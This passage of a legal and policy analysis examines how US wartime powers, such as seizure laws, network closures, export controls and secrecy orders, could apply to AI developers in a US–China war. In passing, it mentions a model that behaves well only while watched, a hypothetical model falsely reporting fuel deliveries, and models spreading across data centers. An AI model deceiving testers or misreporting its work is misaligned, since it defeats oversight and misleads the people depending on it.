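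An order like this would probably make Illinois's annual audit slower and less complete, but would not prevent it. The auditor would arrive months later and record that the developer tested the model for four days instead of 28, and why. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises without copying them. An auditor without a security clearance could not see classified material, so that part of the audit would be impossible unless the government cleared someone. The rest of the audit, including the developer's other models and internal controls, would go ahead. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's findings.

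Whistleblower protection would remain almost fully in force. Suppose a safety engineer tells her manager on day eight that the model is too dangerous to deliver. California and Illinois both protect staff whose job is to address such risks from retaliation when they report them to senior colleagues, a federal authority or the state attorney general. The Pentagon ordered a model but did not order the developer to fire anyone, so firing her would not result from compliance, and section 707 would not protect the company. The company could still deliver the model over her objection.

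Secrecy causes one real conflict. California and Illinois both forbid a developer to sign a contract that prevents safety staff from making protected reports. If the Pentagon requires everyone on the project to promise not to disclose classified information to state officials, the developer can't fully comply with both the state law and the Pentagon's requirement. The federal requirement would prevail, through California's contract exemption or through preemption in Illinois, but only for the classified information. Safety staff could still complain to an inspector general or another federal official with the right clearance, and could tell a state attorney general about dangers that are not classified.

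The Pentagon could prevent most of these disputes by writing the order to allow time for the most important tests, name a cleared federal official to hear staff concerns, and require the developer to meet every state duty that does not delay delivery. All three states also accept reports made under equivalent federal incident rules once state officials have designated those rules, although New York still requires copies and Illinois also requires equivalent audits. If Commerce used section 705 to write such rules before a war, developers could report to a federal office with cleared staff and would have less reason to argue that secrecy prevented them from reporting at all.

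## Seizure, secrecy and other emergency powers outside the Act

If a president found the Defense Production Act too narrow, or Congress let its main powers expire, the president could turn to other emergency laws. Some let the government take over a factory, which the Act has not allowed since 1953. Others let it close communications links, block dealings with foreigners or keep an invention secret. Congress wrote most of these laws with shipyards, telephone exchanges and enemy-owned businesses in mind, so some apply to AI developers better than others.

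### War, authorized force and national emergency

Congress has declared war 11 times, most recently in June 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. A declaration automatically activates standby powers, including powers over manufacturing, communications and foreign trade. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service listed more than 250 powers that can depend on a declared war, the existence of a war or a declared emergency.

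Congress last declared war in 1942 and has since only authorized the use of force, as it did against Iraq in 2002. An authorization does not appear to activate any of the standby powers automatically. A president who had only an authorization to fight China would therefore have to show that the situation met the terms of each law he wanted to use.

The president can declare a national emergency on his own, but this activates only laws that mention national emergencies, and he has to specify which of them he is using. Congress can end the emergency by passing a law, which he can veto.

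Several of the laws refer only to "war". If American and Chinese ships were fighting near Taiwan and Congress had not declared war, a developer could argue that the country was not legally at war. Courts have sometimes accepted such arguments, and Congress amended two laws in response. Laws that also apply when war is "imminent" or threatened largely avoid the problem.

| Power | Trigger | What it could require of a developer | Main limit | Could it restrict a dangerous model? |
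|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 4882 | War or imminent war | Fill military orders, or lose a plant for refusing | Covers goods and factories, not services | Only by displacing other work |
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A national security finding | Much the same | Covers only goods for exclusive military use | Only by displacing other work |
| Wartime procurement law, 50 U.S.C. 82 | War | Hand over output or a factory | Covers only ships and war material | Only by displacing other work |
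| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war, for wire networks | Close network facilities or let the government run them | May not cover computing | Yes, by cutting off access |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Stop or report dealings with foreigners | Needs a foreign interest and exempts most information | Yes, but mainly abroad |
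| Trading with the Enemy Act | Probably a declared war | Give up foreign-owned property | Needs a foreign interest | Yes, if foreigners own part of it |
| Export controls | No war or emergency needed | Get a license before foreigners use a model | May not cover remote use | Yes |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application | Keep an invention secret | Does not cover trade secrets | Restricts a method, not a model |
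| Classification | Government control of the information | Limit who sees it | Does not cover purely private work | Only a version the government controls |

### Compulsory orders and the seizure of plants

Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, formerly section 2538, descends from a 1916 law. When war is under way or imminent, it lets the president order necessary products or materials from any person or manufacturing industry. The recipient must fill the order before other work. If the recipient refuses or will not charge a reasonable price, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and use it to make what the armed forces need. Anyone who disobeys also faces up to three years in prison.

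Section 4882 of Title 10 covers products that a company usually makes or is "capable of" making. This wording comes much closer than the Defense Production Act's to authorizing orders for new products, which would help the government answer James Baker's objection to such orders under the Act. If war with China were imminent, a demand for a version of Claude without its trained safeguards would probably have a stronger legal basis under Title 10 than under the Act.

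The developer could still reasonably argue that section 4882 may not cover access to a model that stays on its own computers, because the section covers "products or materials" but not services. A copy of the weights looks more like a product, so the government might find it legally easier to demand the weights than access, even though handing them over creates a much greater risk of theft. Section 4882 also has no liability shield like the Act's section 707, so a developer should ask officials to cite both laws in a single order.

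The Selective Service Act, best known for the draft, contains a similar power that does not require a war. Under section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president can order goods when he finds that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and can seize a plant, mine "or other facility" if the company fails to deliver. The power covers only goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, so a military version of a model might qualify but the public version would not.

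Before placing any order above $25 million, the president must also notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. An order for AI could easily exceed that threshold, since the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading AI developers allowed for up to $200 million each. The section also lets either house veto a large order. That veto is probably unconstitutional under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, but the waiting period might survive. Officials in a hurry would be tempted to split a large order into several of $25 million or less.

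State and federal laws on employees' health, safety, security and employment standards still apply in a plant seized under the Selective Service Act. Safety engineers in a seized data center would therefore have a good argument that state whistleblower laws protected them.

A third law, section 82 of Title 50, dates from 1917 and applies only in wartime. It covers ships, aircraft and "war material", which includes supplies and whatever is needed to produce them. Its definition of a factory includes a building used for "any process", according to the U.S. Code, which could describe a data center. The president can claim a factory's output or requisition the factory itself, according to the text in PocketLaw's *Procurement of ships and material during war*. He does not seem to need a prior refusal.

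Presidents have kept these laws ready for use. In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed and the air war against Iraq was days away, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place such orders. If the Act's main powers lapse again on December 11, the older laws will still be in force.

None of these seizure powers is a good way to stop a dangerous model. Military orders could displace a training run, and officials who took over a data center could decline to run a particular model there. But Congress authorized these seizures so that the government could produce supplies, and an official who seized a data center to keep it idle would struggle to show that the seizure served that purpose.

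### Truman and the steel mills

Harry Truman tried to seize an industry without using any of the laws Congress had provided. During the Korean War his administration controlled wages and steel prices. In late 1951 the United Steelworkers demanded a raise, and the companies refused unless the government let them charge more for steel. The union postponed its strike while a federal board studied the dispute. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise, the companies rejected it, and the union announced a strike for April 9.

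On April 8, a few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea and the production of atomic weapons. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government, and the workers kept working.

Truman had at least three other options. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, he could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already delayed its strike for more than 80 days at his request. The Selective Service Act would have let him seize a mill only if he had placed orders with the company and the mill had failed to fill them. Title II of the Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property in 1952, but his lawyers considered the procedure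 too cumbersome for a crisis. He relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief.

The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a law or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

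The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and most of them were less absolute than Black. Felix Frankfurter stressed that in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants and decided against it. Tom Clark thought a president might have some emergency power where Congress had been silent, but Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of crisis and Truman had not followed them.

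Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He argued that Truman was trying to carry out defense programs that Congress had enacted, and that Truman had promised to accept whatever Congress decided about the mills. After the ruling, 560,000 workers struck for 53 days and settled on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action, because he can then use both his own constitutional powers and those Congress has given him. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power may depend more on events than on legal theory. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and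 courts can uphold his action only if the Constitution gives him control of the subject and denies it to Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this group.

### Seizing a data center or a set of weights

If war with China were imminent and a developer refused the Pentagon's order for a military model under section 4882, the president would have authorization from Congress to seize the developer's data center, as long as a judge accepted that a data center is a plant that can manufacture supplies. If he seized it without placing an order first, he would repeat one of the mistakes Truman made when he seized the steel mills.

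A president who cited no law at all would probably lose. His lawyers could say that Congress has never considered the seizure of AI systems, which would put the case in Jackson's zone of twilight. The developer could reply that Congress let the Act's broad requisition power lapse in 1953 and kept several narrower laws with conditions attached. The developer has the better argument for a data center, because Congress did consider the seizure of buildings and machines. Weights are a closer case, because Congress in 1953 could not have foreseen that a facility's most valuable contents might fit on a few disks.

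Physical possession might also achieve less than it did in 1952, when Truman could rely on managers and workers who were willing to make steel. Officials who seized an AI developer's building would still need people who understood the system, and they would need the keys if the weights were encrypted. The plant-seizure laws don't let the government conscript engineers. Many developers also rent their data centers, so the president might have to seize the plant of a cloud company that had not refused any order. Officials would probably do better to order a copy of the weights and keep the threat of seizure in reserve.

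Seizing a model to stop it would be hardest to defend under the existing statutes. If a model were about to disable a power grid, a president might seize it first and defend the seizure in court later, and Clark's opinion gives him some support. A court might tolerate the seizure for a few days, but it would be much less likely to let him hold the data center for months when Congress had time to pass a law.

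### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, including in wartime. Just compensation normally means fair market value, and for a temporary seizure the starting point is a fair rent. If a data center has 50,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, using it for 90 days would cost the government about $324 million.

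The statutes differ on how much an owner who disputes the compensation is paid upfront. Under section 82, the president sets the amount, and the owner gets half at once and can sue for the rest, according to FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 82*. Under the Communications Act, the owner gets 75 percent. If the president set the figure at $324 million, a developer that disputed it would first receive $162 million under section 82 or $243 million under the Communications Act.

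Rent might not cover the whole loss. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for most of the Second World War, and the laundry's customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could recover for the lost value of their customer base as well as rent. A developer that could not serve its customers for 90 days could make the same claim, which might be worth more than the rent.

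When the government takes property, it does not have to pay a price that its own wartime demand has inflated. The Supreme Court applied that principle to a requisitioned tugboat in *United States v. Cors* (1949). If military orders tripled the price of renting chips, the government could argue that it owed only the earlier price.

Weights are harder to value because the government can copy them and leave the developer with the original. The best guide is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court treated a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property because a secret's value lies in keeping others out. If the Pentagon kept its copy on a secure network and used it only for work the developer would never have sold, the loss might be fairly small. If officials gave the weights to a rival, the developer could lose most of the model's value. A developer that spent $2 billion training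 a model might claim far more than that, or far less if a better model was due in three months.

The government may owe nothing for destroying property to keep it from an enemy. As Japanese troops approached Manila in 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' storage terminals, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Court refused to order payment for the terminals. An order to erase weights that Chinese forces were about to capture would closely resemble that case. If the government instead ordered a model erased because it was dangerous in itself, the resemblance would be weaker, but the developer's claim might still be weak because courts have long let governments destroy hazards without paying for them. The Court also denied compensation for the temporary closure of the gold mines, but that ruling would be a better precedent for an uncompensated pause in training than for a deletion.

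### Closing or taking over networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act, in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, is one of the few wartime powers that expressly let the government shut something down. Once the president proclaims that a war or threat of war exists, he can close any facility for wire communication or let a federal department use it. He can do the same with radio facilities in a wider range of emergencies. During a war, he can also make carriers give priority to essential communications. His power over wire facilities ends no later than six months after the war or threat is over.

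It is unclear whether this covers a data center. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The cables and switches that connect a model to its users fit that definition. It is hard to call the chips incidental to transmission, because their job is to run the model.

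But a president might not need the chips to stop a dangerous model. If a model were attacking other computers over the internet, closing the data center's outside connections would cut it off, and section 706 seems to allow that in a war. Closing them would do little about a copy that had already spread to other data centers, and it could also disconnect hospitals and banks that used the same building. The section is weaker for commandeering a useful model, because control of a network link does not include a right to use the software at the other end.

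### Foreign property and foreign customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law at issue in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, lets the president block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has any interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government uses the law mostly for sanctions.

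A president could use it to stop a developer from serving Chinese customers, taking Chinese money or training models for foreign clients. Biden's 2023 AI order included a safety measure of this kind. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models useful for hacking.

An American developer's main protection is that the law requires a foreign interest. Officials might try to meet this requirement by pointing to a foreign fund that owned 3 percent of the company, and courts have read "any interest" broadly in terrorism cases. But using a small shareholding to take over a whole American company would invite much the same objection as the tariffs. The law also exempts most trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban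 TikTok, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too.

The government could confiscate property under this law only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who had taken part. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 goes further, letting the president take ownership of foreign property during a war, which probably means a declared one. During the First World War, the government used it to seize the American business of the German drug company Bayer, and later sold the business and its patents. Officials could use the 1917 law to take over a Chinese-owned data center in Virginia and either run the models there or shut them down. The law would be of little use against a developer whose owners were all American.

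### Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

Export controls have become the government's quickest way to stop an American model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and far fewer users. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it turned off both models for everyone within hours.

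The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and reach the abilities of a "cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by this account Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

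Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

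Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security, but had never before used one on an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An essay for the Harvard Law Review called it odd that Commerce relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

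The strength of the government's case depends on what it was controlling. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology, since they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's users never received them. He thinks some dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might also count. The most doubtful theory is that remote use of the model counts as an export. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

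No court seems to have settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls were short-lived. On June 26 Commerce let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the controls, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* described as a joint national security review. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) noted that the models had been offline worldwide for 18 days.

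In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a video interview that the government could do this again. The Information reported the interview on October 19 in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), the interviewers asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and Michael said they were. He cited earlier limits on the export of encryption and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, where he is responsible for the government's relations with developers.

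An export control cannot make a developer supply anything, so it is a poor tool for commandeering a model directly. But Michael's threat was about cooperation in general, and he works for a department that buys AI. Officials who wanted a model without usage restrictions could hint that the developer's foreign sales depended on its agreement. A developer that earned half its revenue abroad would feel that pressure, and one that could not separate foreign users from American ones could lose its American sales too. Willful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act, and the 2018 law shields export decisions from most ordinary court challenges. A developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or retaliated against protected speech.

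The June order was a fast and effective safety tool, but it was crude because it cut off American hospitals as well as Chinese spies, and Commerce published no standard that other developers could follow to avoid a similar order. Commerce has since shown that it can write narrower rules. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced chips. Data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China now need a license for those chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers hardware, so it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

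### Secret patents and classified models

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order on a patent application and withhold the patent if a defense agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation but faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Officials normally have to renew the order every year, but in a war it lasts until a year after the fighting ends.

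The government could use such an order to suppress a dangerous training method if the developer had tried to patent it. But developers keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets, which the law does not cover. The law also does not stop a developer from releasing a model, unless the release would disclose the invention. A separate law lets the government use a patented invention without permission and limits the owner to suing for payment.

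Classification covers more subjects, but under an executive order that Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They could classify a model that a developer built for the Pentagon, along with its test results, but not a model that the developer built for itself with its own money. Anyone without a clearance would lose access to the classified material. A president could rewrite the order but would still need a legal basis for imposing secrecy on private citizens.

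Nuclear weapons are an exception because, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used that law to persuade a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The ban lasted about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. If a model could explain how to design a warhead, officials could argue that its weights contained restricted data and that the developer could not release them. That argument would be much harder to make about biological weapons or hacking, because Congress has passed no similar law for either.

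Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Suppose a developer applied for a patent on a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators, and the Pentagon had the application sealed because the method would also help China. The developer could keep using the method and could ask for compensation. Its American rivals would go on training models without it and might not know it existed.

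## How a US–China war would shape the use of these powers

A US–China war would most likely begin over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. It would cut off the supply of new chips just as the armed forces wanted much more AI, and it would make stolen model weights more valuable to China. Officials would have stronger reasons both to use the Act against companies that objected and to impose some safety rules.

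### Chips, demand and attacks

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces over 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). It also has a plant in Arizona, and President Trump expects the United States to account for half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist, thinks less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production will likely be there by then (IntelliNews, *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected*, 2026). More factories in Arizona would not be enough to replace Taiwan, because Taiwanese companies also package chips and assemble servers. Nvidia's next AI platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

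If a war cut off Taiwan's factories, American companies could still use the AI chips they already had. Suppose they had 10 million in use and were adding 1.25 million a quarter, nine-tenths of them from Taiwan. The cutoff would deprive them of about 1.1 million new chips in the first 90 days and 4.5 million over a year. But if the Pentagon's needs rose from 500,000 chips to 3 million in the first quarter, it would take 2.5 million from other users, more than twice the number lost to the cutoff. On these invented figures, military demand would cause most of the early shortage, and the loss of Taiwan's supply would prolong it.

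The Pentagon already wants more AI than it has. American forces used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, calls for national security agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and to plan for new high-security computing centers. In a war, much of the new demand might be for defending networks. Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing, and someone would have to fix flaws like these before China exploited them.

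Data centers would also be targets. Iranian drones knocked out power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. China would find it much harder to send drones to data centers in Virginia, but it could use hackers or saboteurs to attack their power supply.

Theft might do more lasting damage. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese spies could close most of that gap at once by copying the weights of the best American model, and CSET, a Georgetown University research center, warns that China could rapidly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. China may also depend less on Taiwan by the time of a war, because its regulators are considering banning companies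 such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories.

Judges would probably defer more to a wartime president, and they would have few precedents to guide them. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) notes a "surprising lack of litigation" over the Act, apart from its foreign-investment reviews, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. A developer that won in court might also have delivered its model before the ruling. The Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after it began, and that case moved unusually fast.

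A war would change what officials worried about. A commander without a working model would complain within hours, but nobody could identify an accident that longer testing had prevented. If a model were stolen, both the failure and who was responsible for it would be obvious, so officials would have a personal incentive to take security more seriously than testing.

### A scenario for the first 90 days

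The following hypothetical sequence assumes that China blockades Taiwan and fires on American ships, that Congress authorizes force without declaring war, and that the Act's main powers are in effect.

In the first week, the Pentagon places DX-rated orders for models that four developers already sell, to use for network defense, satellite images and logistics. None of the developers refuses. Commerce uses section 705 to ask every large developer and cloud company where its chips are, who can access its model weights and what its unreleased models can do. Chinese hackers then shut down part of the power grid in Virginia. Homeland Security orders a developer to help with the repairs and gives it six hours to accept the order.

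By the third week, chips already in transit have sold out. The president finds that AI chips are scarce and essential to the national defense, which restricts hoarding and is a step toward rationing. Investigators discover that a contractor has copied part of one developer's weights. Within days, the National Security Agency (NSA) asks all the developers to limit access to a short list of vetted employees. They agree without a formal order, but one has to remove a third of its safety team from the project because those researchers are foreign citizens.

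In the second month, Commerce reserves a fifth of the newest chips for defense work and offers some of the rest only to developers that meet a security standard. The Pentagon asks for a model that its developer has promised to test for 28 days, and after some argument they settle on six days of testing. Another developer refuses to drop a usage restriction and asks a court to block the order, but the judge declines to do so while the fighting continues.

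Around day 70, a unit runs short of fuel, and a supply officer discovers that the model tested for six days had reported deliveries that never happened. The Pentagon withdraws the model for three weeks of tests, and Commerce issues a directive protecting the chips the tests need. The developer tells state officials in New York and Illinois about the incident in vague terms, and the public learns nothing about it before day 90.

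The early steps are the most plausible because officials have used similar powers before and the companies would have reasons to cooperate. The return to longer testing depends on somebody noticing a failure in time. If the false reports had gone undetected, six-day tests might have become normal.

### Security of weights and staff

Safety rules that protect model weights from theft would help the war effort directly, so a wartime government would probably tighten them. These rules include limits on who can access the weights, background checks on staff and protection for data centers. The June memorandum already directs agencies to offer threat intelligence, better physical security and help with vetting personnel, but only to "willing" companies. In a war, Commerce could make the same measures a condition of receiving scarce chips.

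The government has also used section 705 for a similar purpose. According to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, President Obama invoked it in 2011, amid worries about Chinese spying, to make telecom companies describe their networks, including their foreign-made hardware and software. Commerce could ask AI developers similar questions about the computers that hold their model weights.

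But an order cannot produce a secure building quickly. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while the leading models improve in months. In the first weeks of a war, a developer could remove unnecessary access, disconnect some systems from the internet and watch for unusual copying. These steps would stop careless insiders and some hackers, but a determined intelligence service might still get through.

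The Pentagon's own demands could undo some of the benefit of a strict security rule. The June memorandum calls for agencies to exchange models across separate secure networks. If a developer kept its weights at two sites and the government added copies on six networks, China would have eight places to attack instead of two. The rule would therefore have to limit the Pentagon's copies as well as the developer's.

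### Testing for reliability and loss of control

A military would have reason to keep some tests, because it needs to know whether its models work. The June memorandum requires "rigorous" testing and evaluation, and orders the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to write standard methods for both. It also requires systems to be steerable and controllable, which it defines as having behavior that can be shaped, monitored and corrected. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the testing requirement as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

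Testing also takes time. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the memorandum treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates", although faster adoption has historically reduced accountability. Parallel testing means soldiers use a model while testers are still examining it. This may be reasonable for a model that summarizes reports, but is much riskier for one that controls weapons or can act on its own across a network.

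A 28-day test usually sets the country back by less than its length suggests. If the American lead is seven and a half months, the test lasts about an eighth of it, but the developer can usually keep training its next model in the meantime. The country loses only the use of one improved model for four weeks, and the armed forces still have the previous version. That delay could matter a great deal if Chinese hackers were using a new technique that only the improved model could detect, but much less if the new model merely wrote better summaries.

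The history of the Mark 14 torpedo suggests that military self-interest does not guarantee good tests. The US Navy had barely tested the torpedo with live warheads before the Second World War, partly to save money. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, and its detonators often failed. Submarine crews reported problems from the first weeks of the war, but the Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews. The Navy did not fix the last major fault until autumn 1943.

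Officers would notice if a model misidentified ships, just as submarine crews could see that a torpedo had missed, and they would press for better tests. But a model that had learned to behave well only while testers were watching might show nothing wrong for months. Tests for deception and loss of control would therefore be easier to cut than tests of accuracy, even though deception and loss of control could do more harm than inaccuracy. Officials would have the least reason to protect tests of whether the public version of a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, because soldiers would not be using that version.

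The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible, because a supplier should not be able to shut down a system during a battle. But if a developer discovered a serious danger after delivery, it could only warn the Pentagon and ask for permission to fix it. Someone there would need the authority to withdraw the model and enough expertise to understand the warning.

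### Limits on use, public disclosure and audits

A wartime government would be most likely to override rules that limit how the armed forces may use a model, or that let outsiders examine it. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two such limits while it had other suppliers. The June memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, so a company whose model they badly needed might keep its contract.

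The memorandum keeps some limits on military use. It forbids unlawful surveillance, holds commanders responsible for civil liberties and orders the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The government sets these limits for itself and can change them. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to such protections. In a war, a company's contract terms would probably give way first, and soldiers and the public would then have to rely on the Pentagon to follow its own rules.

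Public disclosure was already declining in peacetime. The memorandum has a classified annex, and the framework for reviewing new models was still secret in October. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticized the strategy as ad hoc. War would strengthen the case for secrecy, but it would also give officials an excuse to hide embarrassing failures.

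A government that did not want an independent audit could easily delay it by giving low priority to the auditor's requests for security clearances, staff interviews and time on scarce chips.

### Evidence against this division

The strongest counterexample is the Senate committee that Harry Truman led during the Second World War. It investigated defense contractors from 1941, and in 1943 it found that an Ohio aircraft-engine plant had passed defective engines and that a US Steel subsidiary had faked strength tests. Neither the companies nor the military inspectors had stopped this. As an outside investigator, the committee helped the war effort by finding faults that the people responsible had reasons to conceal, and an auditor of AI tests could do the same.

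But Truman's committee also shows how secrecy can stop an audit. When its investigators began asking about the atomic bomb project, the Secretary of War asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. Officials might well treat the most advanced AI models the same way and let auditors examine only the less advanced ones.

Some limits on military use of AI would also serve American interests in a war. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments would have a strong reason to keep to that limit during a war, because a mistaken launch could destroy them both. The same reasoning could apply to limits on AI in early-warning systems. It would not apply to a limit that mostly benefited civilians, such as a ban on mass surveillance.

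Security rules can make testing worse. Commerce's June export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a wartime vetting rule could exclude many foreign researchers who find dangerous behavior in models, along with the academics and small testing companies that check a developer's work. A government could clear these people in advance, but few officials would make that a priority in the first month of a war.

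There is some evidence that fighting does not automatically loosen controls on AI. In the spring of the war with Iran, the administration created its voluntary review of new models, required testing for military ones and shut off two of Anthropic's models for fear of misuse. But Iran was not a rival in AI, so these steps did not put the US lead at risk. The division is still a reasonable guide to what officials would want in a war with China, but a less reliable guide to what would help them win.

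### Commerce or the Pentagon

Commerce would have formal authority over most orders for compute and models, and it has some relevant expertise. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments of models by May 2026 and had agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That experience would help Commerce decide how long a test should take. But the center depends on the companies' cooperation, and Commerce does not know which military needs are most urgent.

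The Pentagon has far more practice with the Act than Homeland Security or the health department. In 2020 it placed about 300,000 rated orders, while Homeland Security placed 150 and the health department 34 (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024). Almost all of the Pentagon's experience is with ordinary military purchases. The Hudson Institute describes the Pentagon's offices for the Act as often understaffed and lacking the expertise to evaluate many projects, and says other agencies have similar problems.

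Within the Pentagon, the NSA knows the most about how foreign spies break into networks, so it would be well placed to judge whether China could steal a developer's model weights. It has less obvious expertise in biological risks or in detecting when a model is deceiving its operators.

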